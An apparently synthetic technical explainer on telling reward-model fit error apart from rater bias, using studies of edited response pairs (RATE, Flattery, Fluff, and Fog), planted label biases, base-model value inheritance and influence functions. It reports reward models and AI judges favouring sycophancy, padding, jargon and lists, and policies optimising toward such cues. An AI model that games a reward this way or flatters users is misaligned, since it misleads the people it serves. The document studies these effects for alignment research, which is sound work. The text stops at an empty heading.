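Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree can preserve the worst labels. A panel of five is unanimous 59% of the time both when each rater has a 90% chance of catching an error and when each has a 10% chance. When the chance is 50%, the panel is unanimous only 6% of the time. A filter for unanimity would therefore discard most pairs with errors that about half of raters catch, and keep many with errors that nearly all raters miss.

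Unanimity in a small panel is also weak evidence of what the wider population thinks. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these pairs, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. Chance could explain this even if both groups have the same standards. If all four raters came from one population that preferred one response in every pair 80% of the time, with no ties, 11% of such pairs would show opposite winners.

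The disagreements mostly cancelled out in averages. Ranking the six language models in MultiPref by the experts' labels gave the same order as ranking them by the crowdworkers' labels. But a reward model learns from the individual pairs, so the matching rankings give little reassurance that the disagreements won't affect it.

Disagreement also does not prove that any rater is wrong. If raters split 60 to 40 between two poems and the standard is what readers like, 60% of readers may prefer the more popular poem, in which case rater bias is zero. But if 60% of raters choose a true answer over a false one when careful experts would do so 95% of the time, the raters are 2.54 below the standard in log-odds. A developer needs evidence other than the votes to know which case applies, and has to check unanimous pairs as well as divided ones.

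## Testing raters and reward model on the same edited responses

Two ordinary responses differ in many ways at once, so raters' votes don't show why they preferred one. A more direct test uses an edited pair, two responses that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Researchers edit a response to make it longer or more flattering, then have people choose between the two versions and the reward model score both. If people pick the padded version 30% of the time and the reward model's scores imply 60%, padding helps a response more with the model than with people. This conclusion holds only if the edit changed nothing except the padding.

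### Why researchers rewrite twice

Language models can edit responses cheaply, but they tend to make other changes too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite a film review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing only those two versions would suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels, even though the spelling corrections could explain the increase.

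RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) removes this fault with a second rewrite. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives an effect of zero, as expected for an opening vowel.

Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that adds the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that removes it. For a response that starts without the feature, the estimated effect is

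$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

If a response already has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. RATE averages these differences over many responses.

The correction can be large. In another of the paper's examples, an informal answer about the history of shooter games scored 0.117 and a longer rewrite scored 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038 from length. When GPT-4o shortened the rewrite, it still scored 0.147. Length therefore added only about 0.007 here, and the rest of the gain presumably came from tidier prose.

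Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer, adding typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. As the typos increased, the estimate from single rewrites drifted further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero. For several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of longer and shorter answers gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The correlations between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues measured are open to the same objection.

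RATE depends on two assumptions. The side changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, so GPT-4o must correct as much spelling when it adds the feature as when it removes it. The side changes must also affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Under these assumptions, Reber and colleagues prove that the average difference equals the feature's true average effect, apart from sampling error. But if GPT-4o adds facts whenever it lengthens an answer and drops them whenever it shortens one, the longer version will always contain more facts, even after a second rewrite.

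The proof covers the average difference in reward, not each pair. Suppose a feature adds exactly 0.1 to the reward, and leftover side changes add a random difference with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average difference over many pairs is 0.1, but the version with the feature wins only 54% of them. With perfect edits, it would win every pair. A study that counts wins can therefore understate how consistently a reward model favours a feature.

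### Five features, judged by people and by models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to compare people with reward models on five features:

- length;
- structure, such as lists;
- jargon;
- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user;
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, 78 of them written by people. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken it. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites.

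Three people judged each pair. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. For four of the features, the judges were paid crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a screening test. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so the authors judged those pairs.

The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also acted as judges.

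For pair $i$, let $M_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the response in which the feature is stronger, and 0 otherwise. Let $H_i$ be the same for the majority of the three people. The study's two measures are

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i, \qquad \mathrm{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |M_i - H_i|.$$

Skew is how often a judge prefers the stronger version, and people's skew is the average of $H_i$. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree. It ignores the size of the reward gap, so it doesn't test calibration in the sense described earlier.

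| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% | 42% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% | 22% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | About 42% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | 32% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% | 57% |

The reward models' figures are averages over the four models. The miscalibration rate for length follows from the published average and confidence interval, and the last column from the published agreement rates, which count a unanimous panel as 1 and a two-to-one panel as two thirds. The published skews fit totals that exclude the 2 to 15 pairs per feature on which the panel tied or split three ways, so the researchers seem to have left those pairs out. For example, 30 of 89 pairs is 33.7%, and 19 of 91 is 20.9%.

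Reward models and people both chose the more structured version about nine times in ten. Reward models chose the longer version, and the version with more jargon, about 26 percentage points more often than people did. The gap was larger for vagueness, probably 40 points or more, since the average gap across the five features was 20.5 points and the gaps for structure and sycophancy were small.

The language model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

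Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices on these pairs. The mean correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. For length alone, it was −0.09 and +0.67.

The opposite signs of the correlations are more informative than their sizes. If a reward model only exaggerated these people's tastes, its correlation would have the same sign as theirs. People slightly disliked padding, so the models' preference for it must have another source. The models may have learned to use length as a proxy for something else that the training labels rewarded, or whoever supplied those labels may have had different tastes from the people in the test. The means also hide the result for structure, which people clearly favoured.

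### How to read the results

Separating fit error from rater bias requires three rates, measured on the same edited pairs: how often careful judges who apply the standard choose the stronger version, how often raters choose it, and how often the reward model's scores imply that raters would choose it.

| | Raters meet the standard | Raters favour the feature too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Model favours it more than raters do** | Fit error only. Correct the reward model. | Both errors, in the same direction. Correcting the model alone leaves the rater bias. |
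| **Model favours it as much as raters do** | No error on this feature. | Rater bias, copied faithfully. More ratings of the same kind won't help. |
| **Model favours it less than raters do** | Fit error only. The model undervalues the feature. | Errors in opposite directions. Removing only the fit error moves the model away from the standard. |

If raters undervalue the feature instead, the top and bottom entries in the last column change places.

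Structure belongs in the middle row, but the study can't show which column it belongs in. The study takes people's choices as correct when it calculates miscalibration, so a reward model that exactly reproduces a rater bias has a miscalibration rate of zero. A developer who thinks prose would often serve better than a list would count much of the nine-in-ten preference as rater bias. Sycophancy is also near the middle row, though people disagree about how to judge raters' choices there.

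Length and jargon belong in the top row, at least relative to the people in this test. Which column they belong in again depends on the developer's standard. If a developer wants no unnecessary jargon, even 20.9% is too high.

Error on vagueness is harder to attribute to fit error or rater bias because the authors were the judges. They were experts who knew what the experiment was about, so their votes are closer to a measurement of the standard than to a sample of ordinary raters. The gap on vagueness, the largest in the study, is therefore best read as an estimate of the reward models' total error on vagueness, which can't be divided between fit error and rater bias until ordinary raters judge the same pairs.

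Skew is also only a rough substitute for the rates needed for the table, because it counts wins and ignores the size of the reward gap. If raters choose the jargon-heavy version 40% of the time on every pair, a reward model with no fit error has a skew of 0%, while the majority of three raters has a skew of 35%. If raters felt much the same about every pair, this effect would have put the reward models' skew below people's, but in the actual results for length and jargon it was above.

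### What a conflict rate of 39% means

Across all five features, the reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Comparing skew alone would have missed much of this disagreement. For example, if people preferred the flattering version in only the first 50 of 100 pairs and a reward model preferred it in only the other 50, both would have a skew of 50% but they would disagree on every pair. In the actual results for sycophancy, the reward models had a similar skew to people but conflicted with them on 40.6% of pairs.

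A high conflict rate can come from disagreement among people rather than reward model error. If the population is evenly split on every pair, the majority of a three-person panel is equally likely to favor either version, so any model conflicts with it about half the time, even one that predicts the even split exactly. If 60% of people prefer the same version in every pair, the best possible model still conflicts with a three-person majority on 35% of pairs, and a second three-person panel would conflict with the first on 46%.

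The panels in this study were unanimous on 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time. The comparison is rough, because some of the two-to-one panels may include a vote for a tie, but it suggests that chance in the human votes accounts for much of the conflict on those two features.

The reward models' conflict rates are better compared with a fixed rule's than with zero. A rule that always chooses the version with less of the feature conflicts with people whenever they choose the other one, which is 33.7% of the time for length and 20.9% for jargon. The reward models' rates were about 42% and over 50%, so they matched people less well than a rule that used only the feature. On jargon, they did no better than if they had still chosen the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time but picked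 the pairs at random, which would give a conflict rate of about 48%. Their scores seem to have contained no information about which jargon-heavy answers people liked.

For structure, the reward models disagreed with people on 12.6% of pairs, slightly more than the roughly 10% that would result from always choosing the structured version. Most of their agreement with people comes from a shared preference for structure, and there is little sign that the models can detect when people prefer prose.

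### Whose preferences the reward models learned

Fit error is a gap between a reward model and its own raters, but the people in this test had not labelled the training data. Other models had labelled most of it. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of 81,973 pairs, an earlier reward model called ArmoRM labelled 59,539, GPT-4 labelled 8,504 and people labelled 13,930. The four reward models used a later version of the collection, from which Skywork had removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with a benchmark, all labelled by ArmoRM. In that version, ArmoRM supplied 71% of the labels, GPT-4 11% and people 18%.

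Even the 18% overstates how much these models could learn about people's tastes. Nearly half of it comes from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset that records whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses it. A fixed rule then marks refusals as preferred for harmful prompts and compliance as preferred for harmless ones. Only HelpSteer2, about 9% of the collection, contains people's ratings of response quality.

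Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the training labels as human preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, they found that the labels favoured the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. If the sample was typical, ArmoRM produced most of its labels.

That changes the likely explanation for jargon. The labels favoured it 54.4% of the time, the reward models 47.5% and people 20.9%, so the models were much closer to their labels than to people. The same pattern would appear if ArmoRM favoured jargon and the new reward models learned this from its labels, in which case a larger network or more labels from ArmoRM wouldn't help. The comparison is loose, because the 54.4% comes from ordinary pairs, in which a technical answer may also be more thorough. Scoring the edited pairs with ArmoRM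 would show how much of the gap between the newer models and people was inherited from it.

*RM-R1* (2025) reports that in one part of the training data, about 30% of the total, every rejected response contains a marker that opens a chat turn and no chosen response does. A network can get all of those pairs right by detecting the marker, and would then learn little else from them. Another part, OffsetBias, consists of pairs designed to stop reward models from relying on cues such as length. The preference for longer answers survived training on these pairs, so it might be stronger in reward models trained without them.

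The smallest of the four models had also learned from data beyond the set they shared. It started from an existing reward model, according to its developer, Ray2333, who had trained that earlier model on a different mixture of preferences.

The people in the test were also not typical raters. They had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them less tolerant of padding than raters who only pick a response. Checking for errors first had a similar effect on Hosking and colleagues' raters.

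### What else the edits changed

In ordinary pairs, people seem to like longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that always choosing the longer response matches people's choices 57.1% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. In the edited pairs, people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. Both findings can be true because a longer answer in an ordinary pair often contains more information, while most of what an edit adds is padding. Edited pairs therefore measure how much people like padding, and a developer shouldn't use them to decide how long answers should be.

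However, the length edits added more than padding. In the paper's example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds facts, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day, and replaces plain words with phrases like "muscular fortification". A judge who rejects it may dislike the jargon more than the length.

The printed example for vagueness has a more serious problem, which is that the specific answer is in paragraphs while the vague one is a list of eight headed points. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time in the structure test, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. GPT-4o was also instructed to make the specific version go deeper into one aspect of the question, so the two answers differ in content as well as precision.

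For structure, the printed instruction for GPT-4o's second rewrite is to remove agreeable language. It is identical to the sycophancy instruction and doesn't mention structure. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if the researchers used this instruction, the "unstructured" versions may have kept their lists.

RATE can't correct any of these faults, because each one depends on the direction of the edit. Researchers have to read the pairs, and ideally measure the other four features in each one. They also have to check that the edited feature makes sense for the text. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

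*DynaCF* (2026) removes features instead of adding them. It neutralises the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred response in a pair, leaves the rejected response unchanged, and checks whether the reward model's preference flips. This avoids testing the model on unnaturally padded text. A flip shows that the reward model depends on the feature, but people don't judge the edited response, and they might have changed their preference too.

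*RewardExplainer* (2026) treats a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model disagrees with people about the original pair of responses and edits in both directions confirm that the feature affects the model's scores. People don't judge the edited responses, so the method can flag a feature that sways them as much as it sways the model.

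## Changing the labels or the model to see which moves the error

A test on edited pairs can show that a reward model and a group of people disagree, but not why. Retraining gives better evidence of the cause. A developer can change either the labels or the model while keeping the other fixed, and see which one changes the error.

### Same labels, different models

Suppose a developer trains two reward models on the same labels. On a pair of equally accurate answers, one model implies that 75% of raters would choose the longer answer and the other implies 55%. These predictions are 0.90 apart in log-odds. The raters have only one actual choice rate, so at least one of the models has a fit error of 0.45 or more.

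Write $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$ for the two reward differences and $h$ for the log-odds of the raters' choices. Then

$$\hat d_1 - \hat d_2 = (\hat d_1 - h) - (\hat d_2 - h).$$

The right-hand side contains only fit errors, because rater bias is the same for both models and cancels. The comparison therefore needs no new ratings and no agreed standard, but it can't show which model is wrong, and any error that both models share also cancels. Verhoeven and colleagues used the same logic in their memorisation study when they compared models trained with and without a given pair.

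The smallest possible change to a model is a new random seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the seed, which set their starting parameters and the sample of text they were trained on. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the 25 reward models of the largest size were nearly indistinguishable by their accuracy on held-out labels, which averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

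The reward models agreed less when picking the best of 16 new responses. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners more than half the time. Some of those disagreements matter little, because the top two responses may be almost equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also gave a winner a much lower score than the model that picked it did, while models from the same run gave it a score closer to that model's. Some of the fit error therefore began in pretraining, before the network was trained on any ratings.

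### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually start a reward model from an existing language model, called its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the base model's values remains after training on preferences.

Their method came from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. They took ten public reward models and scored every token (a word or part of one) in each model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine were from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently the reward models ranked tokens. One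 developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

To quantify this observation, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". The other covers communion, or relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". They tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

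As answers to a question about the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that gave certain words high scores whatever the question would not produce this reversal. A second set of word lists, covering five moral categories, gave a less clear result. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two families did not reverse, so it may have little to do with values.

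These differences are relative, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The public models also differed in size, training data and training method, so the comparison did not hold the labels fixed. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same split in the base models. They found it in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to the words as answers, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

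They also asked what reward would turn one language model into the other. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives that reward as $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$ plus a constant, where $\pi_1$ is the model before training and $\pi_2$ the model after. The raw ratio is most extreme for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted its logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models. For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens. "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 with a Llama 3 model.

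### What identical training data changed

The controlled experiment trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and another from Gemma 2 2B, using the same labels and training settings. On the Skywork collection of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing. Training on the labels brought the two models closer by raising the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families".

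Christian and colleagues repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection, Unified Feedback. More labels reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it.

That number is not a general threshold. A reward model based on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its distance from the other two did not shrink during training on the Skywork data, and it remained after training on about 100,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. A large gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, the developers of those models used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its values, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data.

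The remaining gap is fit error in at least one of the two models, but the experiment doesn't measure its size because it compares ranks rather than reward gaps. Some of the difference may also come from the setup, since the two base models differ in size and the same settings may suit one better than the other. The researchers also fixed the random seed, so the runs don't show how much the gap would vary by chance, although it recurred across datasets.

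Nobody asked the raters what the greatest thing ever is, so the study doesn't show whether the Llama-based or the Gemma-based model is closer to them, and both may be far off. In the Skywork runs, most of the labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model that is also based on Llama. Scoring the same words with ArmoRM would show which of the two new models had stayed closer to the main source of its labels.

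One-word answers are also unlike most of the responses that people rate, so their scores are largely extrapolation. In the 2025 paper, high-scoring answers several tokens long showed similar patterns, which is some reassurance. But a reward model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" as a complete answer may not prefer individualistic advice when it scores a page about a family quarrel. Finding out would require testing it on full responses and having raters judge the same ones.

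### Same model, different labels

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran the reverse experiment. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and removed every pair in which a response contained bold text or a list. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses differed only in formatting, and the label always favoured the formatted one. Each reward model started from the same eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

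They tested the results by counting how often the reward model scored the formatted version higher in 200 edited pairs for each format, with ties counting as half.

| Biased pairs added | Skew toward bold | Skew toward lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Each model in the table received biased pairs for only one of the two formats, which at 0.70% meant a few hundred pairs. The base model and the rest of the data stayed the same, so the added labels must have caused the increase.

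This error came from the labels, and learning it was the correct result of training on them. The label favoured the list in every added pair, so a model that fit such pairs perfectly would have a skew of 100%, compared with this model's 77.5%. If the labels had come from people, nearly all the resulting preference for lists would be rater bias, and a developer would be wrong to blame the network.

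So few pairs were enough partly because the researchers had removed every other pair with a list, so no other labels contradicted them. Ordinary data has thousands of other pairs with lists, some of them in the losing response, and the same few hundred labels would probably matter less there. The experiment shows that 1% of a dataset can decide how a reward model treats a feature that is rare in the rest, but it doesn't show the same for common features.

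The labels can't have directly taught the 57.5% skew toward bold, since the training data contained no bold text. The preference may have come from the base model. But with 200 pairs, chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% about 3% of the time, and the researchers tested two formats, which raises the odds of seeing such a result in at least one.

A developer can also replace all the labels. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to relabel 155,577 pairs that LMArena visitors had voted on. Gemini agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. The researchers then trained the same small base model on each kind of label and tested it on human votes about expert-level prompts. Training on 45,000 human labels gave a lower loss than training on 110,000 Gemini labels, so the source of the labels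 mattered more than their number.

That result has two possible causes. Gemini's labels may reflect different preferences from the voters', or they may just be more consistent. More consistent labels, like majority labels, would make the reward model overconfident and raise its loss.

### How influence functions trace an error to labels

Retraining a reward model once for each label to measure that label's effect would take far too long. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*.

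The calculation starts from the trained parameters $\theta^*$, which minimise the average loss on the training pairs. Suppose pair $i$ counts slightly more than the others. The best parameters then shift a little, at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra weight on the pair. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ gives the direction in which the pair's own loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the other way. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average loss curves. Where it curves steeply, the other pairs hold the parameters in place and one label can't move them far.

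The next step is to see what this shift does to the loss $L_{\text{val}}$ on a separate validation set that the developer trusts:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

Giving the pair more weight makes the reward model worse on the validation set if $\mathcal{I}_i$ is positive and better if it is negative.

For example, suppose a reward model has a single parameter $w$, the reward for being the longer answer. The longer answer won in six of ten training pairs, so the best fit is $w = 0.405$. In the validation set the shorter answer always wins, and the loss per pair is 0.916. For a training pair that the longer answer won, the gradient is −0.4 and the curvature is 0.24, so extra weight on the pair raises $w$ at a rate of 1.67. The validation loss rises at a rate of 0.6 per unit of $w$, so the pair's influence is 0.6 × 1.67, or 1.0. Removing one of the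 ten pairs is a weight change of −0.1, so the estimated fall in validation loss is 0.10. Refitting the model without that pair lowers the loss by 0.105.

Now suppose the longer answer always wins in the validation set. The same training pair, with its label unchanged, has an influence of −0.67, and the method classifies it as helpful. An influence function uses the validation set as the standard and can only find departures from it.

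Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters in their reward models, so the full Hessian would have 42 million rows and columns. They used an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

### Finding planted labels

Min and colleagues planted labelling errors in a set of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. To create a length bias, they picked a fifth of the pairs and marked the longer response as the winner in each, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the response that two language models had rated more sycophantic. The length validation set held 2,629 pairs in which raters had chosen the shorter response, and the sycophancy validation set held 171 in which they had chosen the less sycophantic one.

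The influence scores separated planted labels from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Four other scoring methods, such as flagging labels to which the reward model assigned a low probability, reached at most 0.62.

These figures make the method sound more useful than it is in practice. At the threshold that catches 80% of the planted length labels, it also flags about a third of the other labels. Because planted labels are rare, only about one in seven flagged labels is planted.

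The length test also had an easy solution. Every planted label favours the longer response, so a rule that flags every pair where the longer response won would catch them all. In the validation data, the longer response won 57% of the time. If the training data were similar before the labels were planted, this rule would have an AUROC of about 0.70 without an influence function. The method does better than that, but much of its success could come from detecting that the longer response won.

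The choice of validation set mattered as much as the one-parameter example suggests. When Min and colleagues used a validation set of pairs in which raters had chosen the longer response, the AUROC for length fell to 0.20, so the method ranked most planted labels as more helpful than the rest.

They then reversed the labels scored as most harmful and retrained. For sycophancy, accuracy on the less sycophantic validation pairs rose from 56% to as much as 72%, above the 63% from the original data with nothing planted. Accuracy on pairs in which raters had chosen the more sycophantic response fell from 74% to 68%. The rise is hard to interpret because they measured it on the same pairs they had used to choose which labels to reverse.

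Driss and colleagues found another limit when they kept only the 10% of LMArena pairs with the most helpful influence scores for science and coding questions. The shorter response had won in 57% of the selected pairs, compared with 40% of the whole pool. A reward model trained on the selected pairs had a test loss of 1.76, worse than the 0.69 expected from guessing. The length skew may be the reason. However, an influence function predicts the effect of a small change in one label's weight, and discarding 90% of the data is a much larger change. When the researchers instead calculated how label weights affect the result over long stretches of training, and adjusted the weights repeatedly, the loss was 0.58.

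### What planted labels can't prove about natural bias

Planted errors are particular labels that someone reversed, so the experimenter knows which ones they are. Natural bias usually can't be traced to particular labels. For example, raters might choose the longer of two equally accurate answers in about 600 of 1,000 pairs, when careful experts would choose it in about 400. No test can pick out the 200 extra labels, because they look the same as the other 400. An experiment with planted errors can check whether a method finds the reversed labels, but natural data may have no definite set of wrong labels to find.

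Min and colleagues did test the original labels. Four people, two of them authors, relabeled the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores for length, without knowing which response the first rater had chosen. They disagreed with 47 of the labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 a tie. They disagreed with only 13 of the labels on 100 random pairs, so the method clearly finds doubtful labels in real data.

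This doesn't show that the raters were biased toward length. The validation set contained only pairs that the shorter response had won, so the method targeted mistakes in favour of longer responses and would find them even if raters made just as many in the other direction, which would be label noise. The researchers could have checked by repeating the survey with a validation set of pairs that the longer response had won and comparing the two counts. If raters wrongly favoured longer responses much more often than shorter ones, that would be evidence of bias.

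A correct label can have a harmful score, as the 38 labels that the judges confirmed suggest. Suppose a longer answer won because it was more informative, but the network learned from the pair that length is good. The pair then hurts performance on a validation set whose winning answers are short. Reversing the label would add a rating error to the fit error, so a harmful score is a reason to reread the pair but not enough reason to change its label.

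### Reading the results of retraining

| What happens to the error | What it suggests | A check to run |
|---|---|---|
| It changes with the random seed | Fit error in the part that changes | Repeat with several seeds |
| It changes with the base model | Fit error, perhaps inherited from pretraining | Try other training settings for each base model |
| It shrinks when the same raters label more pairs | Fit error from too little data | Keep the new pairs similar to the old |
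| It disappears when careful raters relabel the same pairs | Probably rater bias | Retrain on fresh labels from the original raters |
| It is stable across seeds, base models and amounts of data | Rater bias or a shared fit error | Ask the original raters about edited pairs |

The first three results apply only to the part of the error that changes. If five base models give total errors between 0.9 and 1.5, fit error must account for the differences between them, but the 0.9 they all share could come from fit error or rater bias.

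If relabelling by careful raters removes the error, this is strong evidence of rater bias only with a control. The original labels may have been an unlucky sample, in which case new labels from the same raters would also remove the error. Careful raters also make fewer random mistakes, which may make accuracy easier for the network to learn. The network may then stop relying on length even though the original raters never favoured length. Comparing the two sets of labels helps to rule this out. If the original raters were biased toward length, they should have chosen the longer response more often than the careful raters did on the same pairs, by more than random mistakes can explain.

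An error that persists through every change of model can still come from the reward model rather than the labels, because different networks can learn the same shortcut. In the helpfulness data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in a list format, so the raters showed no overall preference for lists. Yet when the researchers trained policies on reward models from five different pretraining runs, about half the responses became lists for three of the five. Combining reward models is a common fix, but averaging the five scores gave the same result.

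The reward models had the same architecture, training text and labels, and policy training led to responses unlike any in the data, where the reward models could all go wrong in the same way. The form of the model can also cause a shared error. When raters' choices don't fit any single score, every well-trained Bradley-Terry model makes the same error, whatever its seed or size. The raters could still have liked lists in some kinds of answer and disliked them in others, which would not show up in the two 8% figures. Testing this would require showing the same raters pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use a list.

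## What optimisation reveals, and the case of sycophancy

Changing the labels or the network shows what a reward model's scores depend on. Training a policy on those scores provides another kind of evidence, because the policy drifts toward whatever scores well, including responses unlike any that people rated. But this training enlarges both reward model error and rater bias.

In the worked example, the panel picks the longer answer 40% of the time and the raters pick it 60% of the time, while the reward model's scores imply 75%. Training raises the odds implied by the reward to the power $\beta$. With even starting odds and $\beta = 5$, a reward that matched the raters would give odds of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, so the policy would write the longer answer 88% of the time. The trained reward gives odds of $3^5$, or 243 to 1, so the policy writes the longer answer over 99% of the time.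 With a reward that matched the panel, it would do so 12% of the time.

As before, developers can't identify the cause from the finished policy alone. A reward that matched the raters' 60% exactly would produce the same policy if $\beta$ were about 13.5. Developers set the penalty, but real training only approximates the optimum, so they don't know the effective optimisation pressure exactly.

### Three measurements during training

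The policy becomes more informative if the developer measures three things at several points in training:

- the average reward, according to the trained reward model;
- approval, or how often raters prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's;
- the standard, using an independent measure such as an answer key, unit tests or experts with plenty of time.

The raters should come from the same population as those who labelled the training data, work under the same instructions and time limits, and not know which model wrote each response. The standard must be measured independently of their judgment, which rules out an AI judge trained on similar ratings.

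| Reward | Raters' approval | Standard | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Falls | Fit error |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | Fit error that offsets a rater bias |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Rater bias |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Neither error outweighs the improvement |

Approval can rise even when fit error is large. In the worked example, the reward model exaggerates a preference the raters do have, so pushing the policy further in that direction still raises their approval. At $\beta = 5$, raters would prefer the trained policy to the starting one 55% of the time, with pairs of equal length counting as half a win. The panel would prefer it 45% of the time. A reader using the table would correctly identify rater bias but miss the fit error.

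Comparing the actual approval rate with the rate the reward model predicts would catch it. The scores imply that raters will prefer the trained policy 62% of the time, but they prefer it 55% of the time. A developer should therefore check whether approval rises as much as the reward model predicts, not just whether it rises.

### When a reward model plays the rater

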